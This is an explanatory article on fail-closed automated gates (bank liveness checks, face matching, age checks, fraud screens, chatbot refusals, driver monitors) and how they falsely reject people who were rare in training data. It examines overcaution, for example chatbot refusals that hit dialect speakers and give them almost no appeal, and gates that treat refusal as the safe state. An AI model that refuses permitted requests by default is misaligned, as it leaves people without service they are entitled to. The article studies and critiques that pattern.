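# AI safety gates that fail closed on people they were not trained for

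## What a fail-closed gate is

A fail-closed gate is an automated check that denies or restricts a service when it cannot reach a confident answer about the person using it. Banks use such checks to confirm identity, websites to estimate age, carmakers to watch for drowsy drivers, payment firms and welfare agencies to look for fraud, and chatbot developers to stop harmful requests. Refusing when in doubt is often the cautious choice, but the programs behind these checks learn from examples, and their confidence tends to be lowest for people who were rare or absent among those examples.

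In July 2023 Pragya Prasun, who had survived an acid attack, went to a branch of ICICI Bank in India to open an account. Indian law requires banks to verify each new customer's identity, a procedure called KYC ("know your customer"). The digital version included a "live photograph", to show that a living person and not a printed picture was in front of the camera. According to NDTV's *She Could Not Blink For Bank KYC*, staff insisted that Prasun blink, which her injuries made impossible. She faced the same demand when she tried to buy a SIM card, and eventually bought one in her spouse's name. After she described the episode on social media, a bank executive offered to make an exception, but she went to the Supreme Court of India instead.

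In *Pragya Prasun and Others v. Union of India and Others*, the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, argued that its rules had never required a blink. A bank official could, for instance, vary the questions on a video call to establish that the customer was live. The rule required only a live customer, but by the time it was applied at branches, it had become a requirement to blink. On April 30, 2025, Mahadevan (2025), writing for the court, ordered the central bank to have banks adopt other proofs of liveness, and ordered the authorities to give a human officer the power to override automated rejections. In August, the Reserve Bank issued a circular, *Compliance with Hon'ble Supreme Court Order dated April 30, 2025* (2025), telling banks and other financial firms to take "appropriate measures".

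### The parts of a gate

A gate is any automated check that a person must pass before getting a service, or that can restrict the service while it runs. It usually relies on a classifier, a program trained on many examples to sort inputs into classes, such as "live face" and "not a live face". Most classifiers produce a score that measures how strongly the input resembles one of the classes. The operator chooses a threshold, the score at which the gate changes its decision.

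Suppose a liveness check gives scores from 0 to 1 and a bank accepts only customers who score above a threshold of 0.9. A false rejection occurs when the gate denies, restricts or flags someone it should have served, such as a genuine customer who scores 0.87. A missed harm occurs when the gate lets through a person or act it exists to stop, such as an impostor who scores 0.93. Raising the threshold reduces missed harms but increases false rejections, and lowering it does the reverse. The operator can avoid this tradeoff only if the classifier's scores for genuine customers and impostors never overlap.

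A gate can also refuse a person without giving them a bad score. Some classifiers can abstain, meaning that they return no decision when their confidence is too low, and the operator must then decide what happens to the person. The system may also never obtain a usable input, which is called a failure to acquire. *Facial Differences and Biometric Identity Check Barriers* (Che, 2026) describes a Google Pixel 9 owner with a small, receding jaw. During setup, the phone repeatedly prompted the owner to raise their chin, and the owner eventually gave up on face unlock. The phone never accepted a picture to compare, so this was not a mistaken match. Face Equality International, a campaign group for people with facial differences, reports the same problem on social media in its survey *Facial Recognition and the Facial Difference Community*, where one respondent got the message that "no face is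 recognized".

Prasun's refusal is closer to these cases than to mistaken matches, because the process stalled at a movement Prasun could not make, before any comparison of Prasun's face with an identity document. This matters in practice because, as Che points out, even the best image-comparison software would have left the Indian applicants waiting for the app to accept a blink.

The harm from a false rejection depends on the exit route, meaning any way past it, such as a retry, another kind of proof, human review or an appeal. The Pixel owner had a good exit route and used a fingerprint or a code. A lockout occurs when no exit route corrects a false rejection in time for the person to get what they needed. An administrative decision can also remove an exit route. India's Department of Telecommunications ended paper-based identity checks for mobile connections from January 1, 2024, then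 reopened them for disabled customers on March 19, after one of the petitioners had complained. During those eleven weeks, customers who could not pass the camera check could not use paper instead.

The number of people a gate wrongly rejects also depends on the base rate, which is the share of all cases in which the thing the gate looks for is present. When the base rate is low, even an accurate gate can make more false rejections than correct ones. For example, if one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent and the gate wrongly stops 1 percent of honest payments, it stops about ten honest payments for every fraudulent one it could catch.

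### Failing open and failing closed

A gate that fails closed denies or restricts service when its check is uncertain, breaks down or gets no usable input. A gate that fails open grants service in the same circumstances. For example, if a fire cuts the power to an electric lock on an office door, a lock that fails open releases so the people inside can leave, while one that fails closed stays locked and keeps thieves out.

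Locksmiths call a lock "fail safe" if it unlocks without power and "fail secure" if it stays locked. Greene, in *Fail Safe vs. Fail Secure*, explains that the terms describe only the outside of the door, and that most products let people out from the inside either way. An electric strike (the powered part of the frame that holds the latch) must be fail secure on a fire door, according to Locksmith Ledger's *Fail Safe vs. Fail Secure*, because a door that does not latch lets smoke and flames spread. Yet iDigHardware's *Fail Safe Access Control* (2018) relays a security consultant's worry about people locked out by such a door, because a fire alarm does not always empty the whole building and occupants may need to get back into their offices while it is sounding.

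So a locked door that protects one person can trap another. Door hardware eases this conflict with a lock on the outside and a handle on the inside that opens without a key. Software gates have no equivalent unless somebody builds an exit route.

Refusing access by default was an early principle of computer security. In 1975 Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, both at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, listed eight design principles for protecting information in computers. One of them, "fail-safe defaults", holds that a system should deny access unless it finds explicit permission. They traced it to a suggestion by E. Glaser in 1965. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* illustrates it with a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders cannot use to get in and insiders may use only in an emergency. Locksmiths use "fail safe" in the opposite sense, for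 a lock that opens when it fails.

Saltzer and Schroeder gave two reasons for denying access by default. First, the designers of a large system will overlook some files, and those files are better locked than open. Second, a faulty mechanism that grants permission tends to refuse somebody, which people soon notice, while a faulty mechanism that lists exclusions tends to let somebody in, which can go unnoticed in normal use.

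Both arguments lose some of their force when the gate judges people. The designers may then have overlooked a customer, who, unlike a file, can be harmed by being locked out. Simte (2025) complains in *Access Denied* that the design of India's identity checks had not accounted for disabled users. Quick detection also depends on the refused person being able to tell someone who can repair the fault. An employee shut out of a company file can call the administrator, but a stranger shut out of a bank's app may simply close it, and the bank then learns little about the fault. One respondent to the Face Equality International survey wrote of banking apps, "I've given up trying". Saltzer and Schroeder counted denial of use as a breach of security, alongside theft and tampering, but they had in mind an intruder who blocks legitimate users, not a protection mechanism that does so by itself.

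The part of their argument about missed harms holds up reasonably well. An impostor who gets through doesn't report it either, and an operator whose gate fails open on every doubtful case may not learn of the losses for months.

Engineers of physical machines instead call a design fail-safe if it breaks down in the way that does the least harm to people, equipment and surroundings. The condition it falls back to is called the safe state. For a train, this is obvious: its brakes clamp shut when air pressure drops, since a stopped train is usually less dangerous than a runaway. An aircraft in flight has no obvious safe state because it can't safely switch off in the air, so its designers rely on spare engines and duplicate controls.

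This standard measures physical harm, so it works poorly for a banking app. Turning a customer away injures nobody, so every refusal would count as safe, even one that leaves somebody without wages or a phone. Even in a car, whether a refusal is safe depends on where the driver is. An interlock that won't start the engine keeps a drunk driver off the road, but it may put a sober driver in more danger if it misjudges them on an empty road at night.

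Evaluating a fail-closed gate therefore includes asking whom the closed state protects and whom it harms. In Prasun's case, the refusal protected the bank, which had duties under money-laundering law, and gave some protection to people whose identities a fraudster might steal. It harmed Prasun. The Indian rules covered both interests. The central bank told the court that its directions also forbid customer policies that deny banking to the public, especially to financially or socially disadvantaged people. A check that treats refusal as the safe outcome fulfills only the duty to keep fraudsters out.

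### Opposite names for the same error

Research on these gates is harder to compare because different fields give opposite names to the same mistake, which is flagging or rejecting a person who did nothing wrong. In statistics, a "positive" is a case where the classifier reports the thing it looks for. A drowsiness detector looks for drowsiness, so engineers record a false positive when it sounds an alarm at an alert driver. A face matcher looks for a match, so engineers record a false negative when it misses the match and turns away the rightful holder of a passport.

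An adult whom an age check wrongly turns away is a false positive if the developers built the classifier to detect minors, but a false negative if they built it to detect adults. A reader who sees only a "false positive rate" of 2 percent therefore cannot tell whether it counts adults shut out or minors let in.

"False rejection" avoids the problem because it describes what happens to the person, whichever label the engineers would use. It covers the alert driver, the passport holder and the adult at the age check. "Missed harm" likewise covers the other error, as with the drowsy driver who gets no alarm, the impostor with somebody else's passport and the child on an adult site.

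### Five gates, and the difference between a warning and a refusal

Five kinds of gate raise this problem in everyday life, and they differ most in what happens when the system is uncertain. Measurements show that they reject some groups more often, but for other groups there is little evidence beyond complaints or a plausible mechanism.

| Gate | What it guards against | What uncertainty can trigger | Known or suspected to face more false rejections | Usual exit route |
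|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver monitoring and alcohol interlocks | Drowsy, distracted or drunk driving | Warning; loss of driver assistance; an engine that will not start | Drivers with narrow or drooping eyelids; people with too little breath for the sensor | Dismissing the alert, repeating the test, a medical exemption |
| Identity verification | Impersonation, money laundering | Request to retry; refusal | People with facial differences; people with darker skin, in some systems | Another document, a video call, a visit in person |
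| Age checks | Minors reaching adult content or products | Refusal; a restricted account | Adults just over the age limit, or who look young | An identity document or a bank card |
| Fraud screens | Stolen payments, false benefit claims | Held payment, frozen account, suspended benefit | People with short financial records or unusual but honest transactions | A phone call, documents, a formal appeal |
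| Chatbot refusals | Help with violence, crime or self-harm | Refusal; a vaguer answer | Speakers of some dialects and of less widely written languages | Rephrasing, or another source; seldom an appeal |

Some gates warn people but let them decide whether to continue, while others deny them the service. A mistaken drowsiness warning annoys a driver who is wide awake, but a mistaken fraud flag that freezes an account can leave someone unable to pay the rent. Both are false rejections, but a warning becomes a lockout only if it keeps the person from the service, so a count that combines warnings and refusals is a poor measure of the harm. The same classifier can feed both kinds of gate. For example, a carmaker may use one estimate of the driver's attention first to sound a chime and later to switch off assisted steering.

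In practice a warning can come close to a denial. The British government's passport application website ran software that checked whether a photo met the rules, for example that the applicant's mouth was closed. It made mistakes with dark-skinned applicants. DIGIT, a technology news site, reported that it mistook Joshua Bada's lips for an open mouth. In October 2020 Biometric Update's *A year later and UK passport biometric face scan system* reported that the checker was still rejecting more photos of women with darker skin than of anyone else. The Home Office said that applicants could override the result and submit the photo anyway. But the website also warned them that they could face problems if the photo didn't meet the standard, and one critic told DIGIT that this might make people hesitate. An applicant with a good photo then had to choose between taking another one, which the software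 might reject for the same reason, and submitting the first at the risk of a delayed passport.

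## Why unfamiliar people are rejected more often

A false rejection can result from a picture taken in bad light, from features that describe some people poorly, or from a threshold that the operator chose with other people in mind. These causes add up, and they need different repairs, since better lighting doesn't correct a badly set threshold. The clearest examples come from face matching, in which a program compares two pictures and scores how alike they are.

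### Poor pictures and ill-fitting features

When a face matcher fails to match two photos of the same person, the cause is often a poor photo. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a collection of test results from the American standards agency, gives two examples: too little light on dark skin or too much on fair skin, and a camera that captures a very tall or very short person's face at an angle because nobody adjusts it. These people may be rejected because the camera was set up for others, not because their faces are hard to recognize.

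Software that checks picture quality can cause rejections one step earlier. Some quality measures use only the brightness of the face, which depends partly on skin color, as *State of the Art of Quality Assessment of Facial Images* (2022) points out. A gate that refuses "dark" pictures could therefore keep asking a dark-skinned person for retakes.

Hairstyles also affect how often face matchers falsely reject people. Matchers falsely reject women more often than men, and *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023) reviews experiments by Albiero and colleagues that trace much of this gap to how much of the face is visible. In mugshot-style photos, the face filled 25 to 45 percent of the picture for most women and 45 to 70 percent for most men, largely because of hairstyles. The researchers then masked the photos and selected men's pictures so that both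 sexes showed about the same area of face. Among African American and white people, women's false rejection rate fell to the men's level or slightly below it. The matcher was still the one trained on too few women, so most of the gap in these groups came from the test pictures rather than the training data, which many people had blamed.

Training data does matter at the next step, when a face matcher turns each picture into a list of numbers, called features, and compares the lists. Training selects features that tell apart the people in the training set, and these may not work as well for anyone else. In *Frequency Matters*, Huber, Boutros and Damer (2025) trained one matcher on 28,000 people from four ethnic groups and four more matchers with one group left out of each. Accuracy dropped sharply for whichever group was missing.

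Features can also fit an individual badly. *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (2021) found that when a face matcher compared two photos of the same person, the match scores were lower on average if a gender classifier had misjudged that person's gender in at least one photo. This held for both matchers, all three gender classifiers and all four demographic groups in the study. Many of these people belong to groups with plenty of training examples, so a table of error rates by sex and race could miss them.

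### How a lower score becomes a rejection

Suppose a gate scores users and accepts anyone above a threshold. Suppose also that genuine users' scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), with a mean of 3 for the majority and 2 for a minority, and a standard deviation of 1 in both groups.

| Threshold | Majority rejected | Minority rejected | Ratio | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3% | 15.9% | 7.0 | 13.6 points |
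| 1.5 | 6.7% | 30.9% | 4.6 | 24.2 points |

A threshold of 1 lies two standard deviations below the majority's mean but only one below the minority's. Far fewer people score in the tail of a bell curve than near its middle, so this modest shift makes the minority's rejection rate seven times the majority's. Raising the threshold to 1.5 lowers that ratio but widens the gap in percentage points, so whether the stricter gate is more equal depends on the measure.

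A difference in spread has a similar effect, but comparing average scores would not reveal it. If the minority's mean were also 3 but its standard deviation were 1.5, the gate would reject 9.1 percent of the minority at a threshold of 1, about four times the majority's rate.

Having less training data does not always lower a group's match scores. *Characterizing the Variability in Face Recognition Accuracy Relative to Race* (2019) found that every matcher it tested gave African Americans higher scores than white people, both for two photos of one person and for photos of two different people. At a shared threshold, African Americans get fewer false rejections, but an impostor can pass as one of them more easily. NIST lists under-representation in training as a possible cause of such differences in scores. Picture quality can change which group is falsely rejected more often. *Exploring Causes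 of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* reports that a large 2019 test found more false rejections for white people in mugshot-quality photos and more for African Americans in poorer ones.

Unfamiliarity raises false rejections only at gates where it pushes genuine users toward the refusing side of the threshold. This might happen when a liveness check assesses a face unlike its training examples.

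### When a classifier may abstain

Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best way to choose the cases on which a classifier abstains. Let p be the probability of the most likely class for a given input. If the classifier answers, it errs with probability 1 − p. It should abstain when the expected cost of that error exceeds the cost of abstaining:

(1 − p) × cost of an error > cost of abstaining

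If sending a case to a human reviewer is a tenth as bad as making an error, the classifier should abstain whenever p is below 0.9. No other rule gives a lower error rate with the same number of abstentions.

Chow's rule requires the true probabilities, but a real classifier only estimates them. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that the rule is not optimal when the estimates are wrong, and reports better results on remote-sensing images with a separate cutoff for each class. The rule in this form also assigns the same penalty to every abstention, whether or not a rejected bank customer can easily visit a branch.

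In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested how abstention affects the group a classifier serves worst. They used five datasets in which a misleading shortcut usually gives the right answer. In one, a set of chest X-rays, patients with fluid around the lung often have a chest tube, so a classifier can learn to look for the tube. It then does badly on patients who have the fluid but no tube, including the untreated patients a doctor most needs to find.

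The researchers trained ordinary classifiers, then raised the confidence threshold step by step and measured the accuracy of the answers that remained. Average accuracy improved on all five datasets. The worst-off group fared differently:

| Dataset | Task | Misleading shortcut | Worst-off group's accuracy as abstentions rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, 202,599 photos | Hair color | Gender | Falls |
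| CivilComments, 448,000 comments | Toxic or not | Mention of Christianity | Mixed |
| Waterbirds, 11,788 photos | Water bird or land bird | Water or land in the background | Mixed |
| CheXpert-device, 156,848 X-rays | Fluid around the lung | Chest tube or other device | Mixed |
| MultiNLI, 412,349 sentence pairs | Whether one sentence follows from another | Negation words | Rises slowly |

On MultiNLI, abstaining on half of all cases raised the worst-off group's accuracy from 65 to 75 percent, but the next-worst group's accuracy rose from 77 to 95 percent.

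The explanation lies in the margin, Jones and colleagues' term for the classifier's confidence, counted as positive when the answer is right and negative when it is wrong. A confidence threshold of 1 removes every case with a margin between −1 and 1, leaving the confident right answers above 1 and the confident wrong answers below −1.

Suppose one group's margins follow a bell curve with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. Without abstention, 84 percent of the answers are right, and a threshold of 1 raises this to 96 percent. For a second group with a mean of −0.5, the same threshold lowers accuracy from 31 percent to 18 percent, because most of the remaining answers are confident errors. Jones and colleagues proved that, for a broad family of symmetric distributions that includes the bell curve, abstaining more helps a group whose accuracy starts at 50 percent or higher and hurts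 one that starts lower. The CelebA result fits, since the worst-off group there started below 50 percent. The proof does not cover lopsided distributions, such as those for Waterbirds and the X-rays.

Groups above 50 percent can still fall further behind. The researchers compared each classifier with an imaginary one that had the same overall accuracy but spread its errors evenly, without regard to group. The real classifiers did worse for the worst-off group.

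Abstentions themselves do harm at a fail-closed gate, but Jones and colleagues left the question of how they are distributed across groups to later work. In *The Margin Knows the Background*, Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026) measured this distribution in three image classifiers, using one threshold for all groups. They proved that groups get equal shares of answers at every threshold only if the confidence score is statistically independent of group membership. On Waterbirds, they set the threshold to answer about 80 percent of cases. When they used the gap between the best and second-best class, a common confidence score, the share of answers for the least-served group was 13 to 22 percentage points below the overall share. Using the strength of the best match alone cut that shortfall to between 4 and 6 points but raised overall error by about 2 points. On NICO++, a collection of everyday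 objects in different settings, the same change raised error in the worst setting by 5 to 7 points and did little to reduce the shortfall in one of the three classifiers. These results come from pictures of birds and objects, so they don't measure rejection rates for people, but they show that changing the score does not always fix the disparity.

Abstention rates can also be fairly similar across groups. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) studied programs that predict whether a student will answer a question correctly. With abstention set at 20 percent overall, the rate stayed between 19 and 22 percent for female students, male students and those of unspecified gender. It rose with age, from 15–18 percent in the younger school years to 22–29 percent in the older ones.

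### Missing data, ambiguous inputs and confident mistakes

A classifier's uncertainty can be aleatoric, meaning it comes from chance or an ambiguous input, or epistemic, meaning it comes from having too few similar examples. *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* (2026) explains that epistemic uncertainty shrinks toward zero as the sample grows, while aleatoric uncertainty remains, as with the toss of a fair coin. *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) places aleatoric uncertainty where the classes overlap and epistemic uncertainty where several models fit the training data but disagree about the new case.

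A retake may solve the problem when a photo is too blurred to show whether the eyes are open. But if the photo is sharp and the eyelids have a shape that was rare in training, ten retakes may all fail, and the developer has to collect more examples of that shape.

A single confidence score does not show which kind of uncertainty it reflects. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) discusses this problem in consumer credit, where past discrimination and under-representation can leave some applicants with incomplete or noisy records. The model is then less certain about them, even if they are creditworthy. Its probabilities may also be systematically wrong for their group, an error developers could correct. Either way, these applicants are more often labelled "uncertain" and sent to slower manual review.

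A classifier can also be wrong about unfamiliar people with high confidence. Most classifiers assign every input to one of their classes, even an input unlike anything in training. An unfamiliar input may fall far from the boundary between two classes, where the computed probability is close to 0 or 1. If a drowsiness detector has learned to associate a narrow eye opening with sleep, it can return "drowsy" with high confidence for an alert driver with narrow eyes.

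*Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) reports on a model of survey data whose confidence did not match its accuracy. Across twelve groups defined by ethnicity and education, average confidence ranged only from 56 to 58 percent, while accuracy ranged from 44 to 55 percent. Accuracy was lowest for Hispanic college graduates, for whom the model's confidence was still 56 percent. A cutoff on confidence would hardly separate this group from the others.

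For the same reason, sending "uncertain" scores to a human reviewer does not protect everyone who needs it. Suppose the gate in the invented example accepts scores above 1.5, refuses those below 0.5 and sends the rest to a reviewer. The reviewer gets 6.1 percent of majority users and 24.2 percent of minority users, and may well accept them. But the gate refuses another 0.6 percent of the majority and 6.7 percent of the minority without review, a rate about eleven times as high for the minority.

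### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

Engineers try to catch a classifier's confident mistakes with an out-of-distribution detector, a program that estimates whether an input resembles the training data. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023) combines this detector with a confidence test, so the classifier abstains if its confidence is low or the input looks too unusual. The paper leaves the effect on subgroups to future study.

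That effect could be large, because people who were rare in training may look unusual to such a detector. *Mapping DNN Embedding Manifolds for Network Generalization Prediction* (2022) proposes that developers use this to spot pictures of people from under-represented groups before harmful failures occur, and label those pictures to improve the system. A fail-closed gate, however, rejects the people the detector flags.

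In *Foundations for Unfairness in Anomaly Detection*, Livanos and Davidson (2024) measured whom two detectors flag, using 63,233 photos of well-known people and 111 labels such as "beard" and "gray hair". One detector compresses each photo and flags those it cannot reconstruct well. The other maps all photos toward a central point and flags those that land far away. Under-representation was one cause of over-flagging, because a detector with limited capacity uses it for common features.

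In more than 70 percent of the 222 combinations of label and detector, a group's flag rate was within about 20 percent of everyone else's. The exceptions were hard to predict. In the CelebA photos, the reconstruction detector flagged people with beards about 3.2 times as often as others, but the central-point detector flagged them only 1.3 times as often. For people with gray hair, the pattern was reversed, with ratios of 1.1 and 2.4. An operator who switches detectors may therefore stop excluding one group and start excluding another. Fewer than 2 percent of groups fared badly every time, among them people with a double chin or a hat. Overall, the central-point detector, which defines normal more narrowly, was less fair.

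### What technical remedies can repair

Taking better images is the least contentious fix because it doesn't require knowing which group a person belongs to. *Face Recognition Accuracy Across Demographics* (2022) recommends adjusting the light until the brightness of the facial skin falls between 160 and 205 on a scale from 0 to 255. The study measured mistaken matches between different people, so it is an inference that this adjustment would also reduce false rejections. Banks also can't control the lighting when customers photograph themselves at home.

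More representative training data helps people who were missing from it, but equal numbers do not guarantee equal accuracy. In *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy*, Albiero and colleagues trained face matchers on sets that ranged from all women to all men. Accuracy on white women was 94.9 percent after training on men alone and 97.5 percent after training on equal numbers of men and women. Accuracy on white men was 99.2 percent with the same balanced set. Training sets with 75 percent women gave the smallest gap between the sexes, though not the highest accuracy for either.

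Linghu, Mohammad and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning*, offer a reason why balancing falls short. It can bring the groups' average scores closer, but a strict gate makes its errors in the tails of the score distributions. Their training method targets the tail and improved fairness more than balancing did. According to *Balancing Beyond Discrete Categories* (2025), which replaces yes-or-no group labels with continuous ones, some examples from a group are also more useful than others.

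Developers can also train for the worst-off group. Ordinary training minimizes the average error, which a large group dominates. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) instead minimizes the error of whichever group is doing worst. When Jones and colleagues used it on their five datasets, abstaining more improved accuracy for the worst-off group as well as on average, although small gaps remained on Waterbirds and the X-rays. The method needs group labels during training, so it can't protect people whom nobody has labeled as a group. It also has little data to learn from when a group has only a handful of examples.

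Calibration makes a classifier's confidence match how often it is right. One popular method, conformal prediction, returns a set of possible labels and guarantees that the set contains the true one in, say, 90 percent of cases. The set is larger when the classifier's confidence is low. The 90 percent is an average across everyone, so the rate may be lower for a minority group. Developers can calibrate each group separately to address this.

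Calibrating each class separately worked well in *A Quiet Failure in Calibrated Virtual Screening* (2026), which studied chemical compounds, not people. The scoring deducted 5 points for a wrong answer and half a point for a laboratory test. Over 1,000 decisions on the rarer class, a classifier that never abstained lost 1,496 points. Ordinary conformal prediction still lost 1,337 because it abstained on the wrong compounds. Separate calibration gained 220.

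Calibrating separately for each group helps small groups less reliably. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026), a study of Alzheimer's disease predictions, found that separate calibration fell short of its guarantee when a subgroup contributed few patients. Shared calibration failed when a subgroup had more extreme errors than the population. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) suggests supplementing a small subgroup's evidence with evidence from the broader groups it belongs to, and abstaining only when the evidence rules out every consistent prediction. This avoids penalizing a group for being small, but people who differ from the broader group may get a decision that does not suit them.

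Calibrating a model separately for each group can make its benefits more unequal. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024) asked 600 participants to identify occupations from photos or biographies, or emotions from voices. Some participants worked unaided and others saw prediction sets, which are lists of possible labels. In the photo task, calibrating by age group cut the largest difference in coverage from 11.4 to 2.6 percentage points. But it raised the largest difference in average set size from 0.75 to 3.16 labels, because the harder groups needed longer lists to reach 90 percent coverage. Longer lists help people less, and the benefit became more unequal in all three tasks, though many of the results for single groups were not statistically significant.

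A gate that serves people only when the set contains a single label would refuse anyone who gets one of those larger sets. *Tilted Mondrian* (2026) argues that large sets may be unavoidable where the input is truly ambiguous.

Operators can instead give each group its own threshold. In the invented example, a threshold of 0 for the minority would reject 2.3 percent of its genuine users, the same as the majority's rate at a threshold of 1. How many impostors would pass depends on how they score. Suppose those who target the majority score 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 1, so that 15.9 percent of them pass. If impostors who target the minority score one point lower, 15.9 percent of them also pass, and the separate threshold removes the disparity without making the minority easier to impersonate than the majority. If impostors who target the minority also score 0 on average, half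 of them pass.

Separate thresholds for each group work when a group's scores have only shifted, but not when genuine users and impostors have become harder to tell apart. *Impact of Blur and Resolution on Demographic Disparities in 1-to-Many Facial Identification* (2023) found a case where the scores had only shifted. The matcher separated genuine pairs from impostor pairs best for African American men, yet at a shared threshold it made more false matches for them than for white men. However, the gate must know a person's group to apply a separate threshold, as *Balancing Biases and Preserving Privacy on Balanced Faces in the Wild* (2021) notes, and whether such treatment is fair or lawful is a separate question.

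Setting a separate threshold for each person avoids group labels and suits people with unusual faces, but *A framework for improving the performance of verification algorithms* (2014) warns that it leaves even less data for setting each threshold. It also requires earlier records of the person. A driver monitor can gather these by calibrating to one driver's eyes, but a bank has none for a new customer.

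Sometimes a gate rejects innocent people because the signal it uses to detect harm also appears in what they do. *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) found this in AI-text detectors. Across 56 detectors, those that worked best on text from unfamiliar AI systems also tended to flag more of the formal writing by humans, because both kinds of text are highly typical. To catch 90 percent of the text from new AI systems, one detector had to flag 69 percent of formal human writing from an unfamiliar source, compared with 13 percent from a familiar one. None of the fixes the researchers tried removed these false rejections without weakening the detection of new systems.

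## Driver monitoring and alcohol interlocks

Cars check whether a driver is fit to drive in two main ways. Driver monitoring uses a camera to look for drowsiness or distraction and usually responds with a warning. An alcohol interlock tests the driver's breath and keeps the engine from starting if it detects too much alcohol or the driver blows too little air. A 2021 US law calls for technology in every new passenger car that automatically detects an impaired driver and stops or restricts the car.

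### From an infrared image to an alarm

A driver-monitoring camera usually lights the driver's face with infrared, which people can't see and works at night. Software finds the face in each image and marks points around the eyes, called landmarks. It uses these to work out how wide the eyes are open, and combines them with the pupils and the angle of the head to work out where the driver is looking. Everybody blinks, so a single image of closed eyes means little. Instead, the software calculates the share of time the eyes were closed over about the past minute. If that share exceeds a threshold, the car responds, for example with a chime.

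The eye aspect ratio, a common measure of eye opening, divides the height of the eye by its width. It uses six landmarks: the two corners (p1 and p4), two points on the upper lid (p2 and p3) and the two points below them on the lower lid (p6 and p5).

Eye aspect ratio = (|p2 − p6| + |p3 − p5|) / (2 × |p1 − p4|)

Each pair of bars stands for the distance between two points. The ratio stays the same when the driver leans toward the camera, because height and width grow together. It falls as the eye closes, but it also differs between people whose eyes are fully open.

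Suppose a car counts an eye as closed whenever the ratio of its height to its width is below 0.20, and sounds an alarm when the eyes are closed more than 15 percent of the time. A driver whose open eyes are 30 pixels wide and 9.6 pixels high has a ratio of 0.32. If this driver blinks 15 times a minute, for a fifth of a second each time, the software counts the eyes as closed 5 percent of the time, and the alarm stays off. A second driver is just as alert, but has open eyes that are 30 pixels wide and only 5.7 pixels high, a ratio of 0.19. The software counts these eyes as closed all the time, so the alarm sounds continuously.

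A cut-off based on each driver's own baseline avoids this. If the car measures the driver's open-eye ratio at the start of the trip and sets the cut-off at 70 percent of it, the second driver's cut-off is 0.133, and only the blinks count as closed. The first driver's cut-off rises to 0.224, so the check also detects when this driver's eyelids droop to 0.21, which the fixed cut-off would count as open.

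Calibration has its own weaknesses. If the second driver sets off already tired, with a ratio of 0.15, the cut-off drops to 0.105, and the car later misses a droop to 0.12. A slightly misplaced landmark also matters more for narrow eyes, because the difference between "open" and "closed" is 1.7 pixels for the second driver and 2.9 for the first. Calibration can't help when the software doesn't find the eyes, for example behind dark sunglasses.

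In July 2022 drivers in China complained on social media about false distraction and drowsiness warnings. According to Yicai Global, a business news service, one owner of a car from XPeng, a Chinese electric vehicle maker, wrote that the system mistook his small eyes for a sign of distraction or sleep. XPeng said it was addressing the complaint. Chang Yan, a car commentator, had the same problem with General Motors, Nio and Voyah cars, and the Voyah blew cold air in his face in winter to keep him awake.

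An engineer at one carmaker told Yicai Global that the systems probably did not recognize some types of face and that the algorithms needed an update. Chang pointed out that some of the cars came from Europe and the United States, where developers had worked mainly with local faces. That probably doesn't explain every case, because XPeng, Nio and Voyah are Chinese brands, though they may have bought software developed elsewhere. It is unclear from the complaints how common the problem was. Only 2.7 percent of newly insured vehicles in China had driver monitoring in 2021, so few drivers could have noticed it.

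### Tests on different groups

An early audit shows how hard it is to measure the problem. In *The Dangers of Drowsiness Detection*, Grzelak and Brandao (2021) tested a program that predicts drowsiness from the length, depth, speed and frequency of a person's blinks. They used videos that 60 people had filmed of themselves for about ten minutes each while alert, drowsy and in between ("low vigilant"). They measured accuracy for each group twice, first with other members of the group in the training data and then with the whole group left out.

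| Group | People | Accuracy with the group in training | Accuracy with the group left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 51 | 57.5% | 56.2% |
| Female | 9 | 70.4% | 81.5% |
| Caucasian | 10 | 66.7% | 60.0% |
| Non-white Hispanic | 5 | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Indo-Aryan and Dravidian | 30 | 56.7% | 58.9% |
| Middle Eastern | 8 | 50.0% | 62.5% |
| East Asian | 7 | 66.7% | 47.6% |

Accuracy for East Asian participants fell by 19.1 percentage points when the training data contained no East Asians. But the seven East Asian participants supplied only 21 videos, so the drop amounts to four more mistakes. Accuracy rose for three groups, including Middle Eastern people, when the researchers left them out of the training data. Grzelak and Brandao concluded that the program generalizes poorly to unfamiliar groups. The East Asian result fits that conclusion, but the full table gives it little support.

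The researchers also found a bias toward the answer "drowsy". When Middle Eastern participants had described themselves as low vigilant, the program called them drowsy in seven videos out of eight. For Indo-Aryan and Dravidian participants the share was 66 percent, compared with 43 percent for East Asians and 20 percent for the other two ethnic groups. The program did not call any alert video from the two worst-affected groups drowsy, but it labeled three of the eight alert Middle Eastern videos low vigilant. A car that responds to any loss of alertness would therefore have flagged some of these alert drivers, though a car that responds only to "drowsy" would not.

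Some of the disparity may come from the labels, because participants rated their own drowsiness and groups may differ in how they do so. Poor blink measurement may also contribute. Grzelak and Brandao counted 24 men with significant facial hair, shaded eyes or dark skin, and noticed that men often touched their faces, which led the software to miss blinks or detect false ones. Nearly all the participants sat indoors looking at a screen, so the results may not apply in a moving car.

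According to the audit, a car that restricts sharp turns or hard braking because it wrongly classifies the driver as drowsy could prevent the maneuver that would have avoided a crash. Even a needless alarm can annoy or stress a driver enough to make them less attentive.

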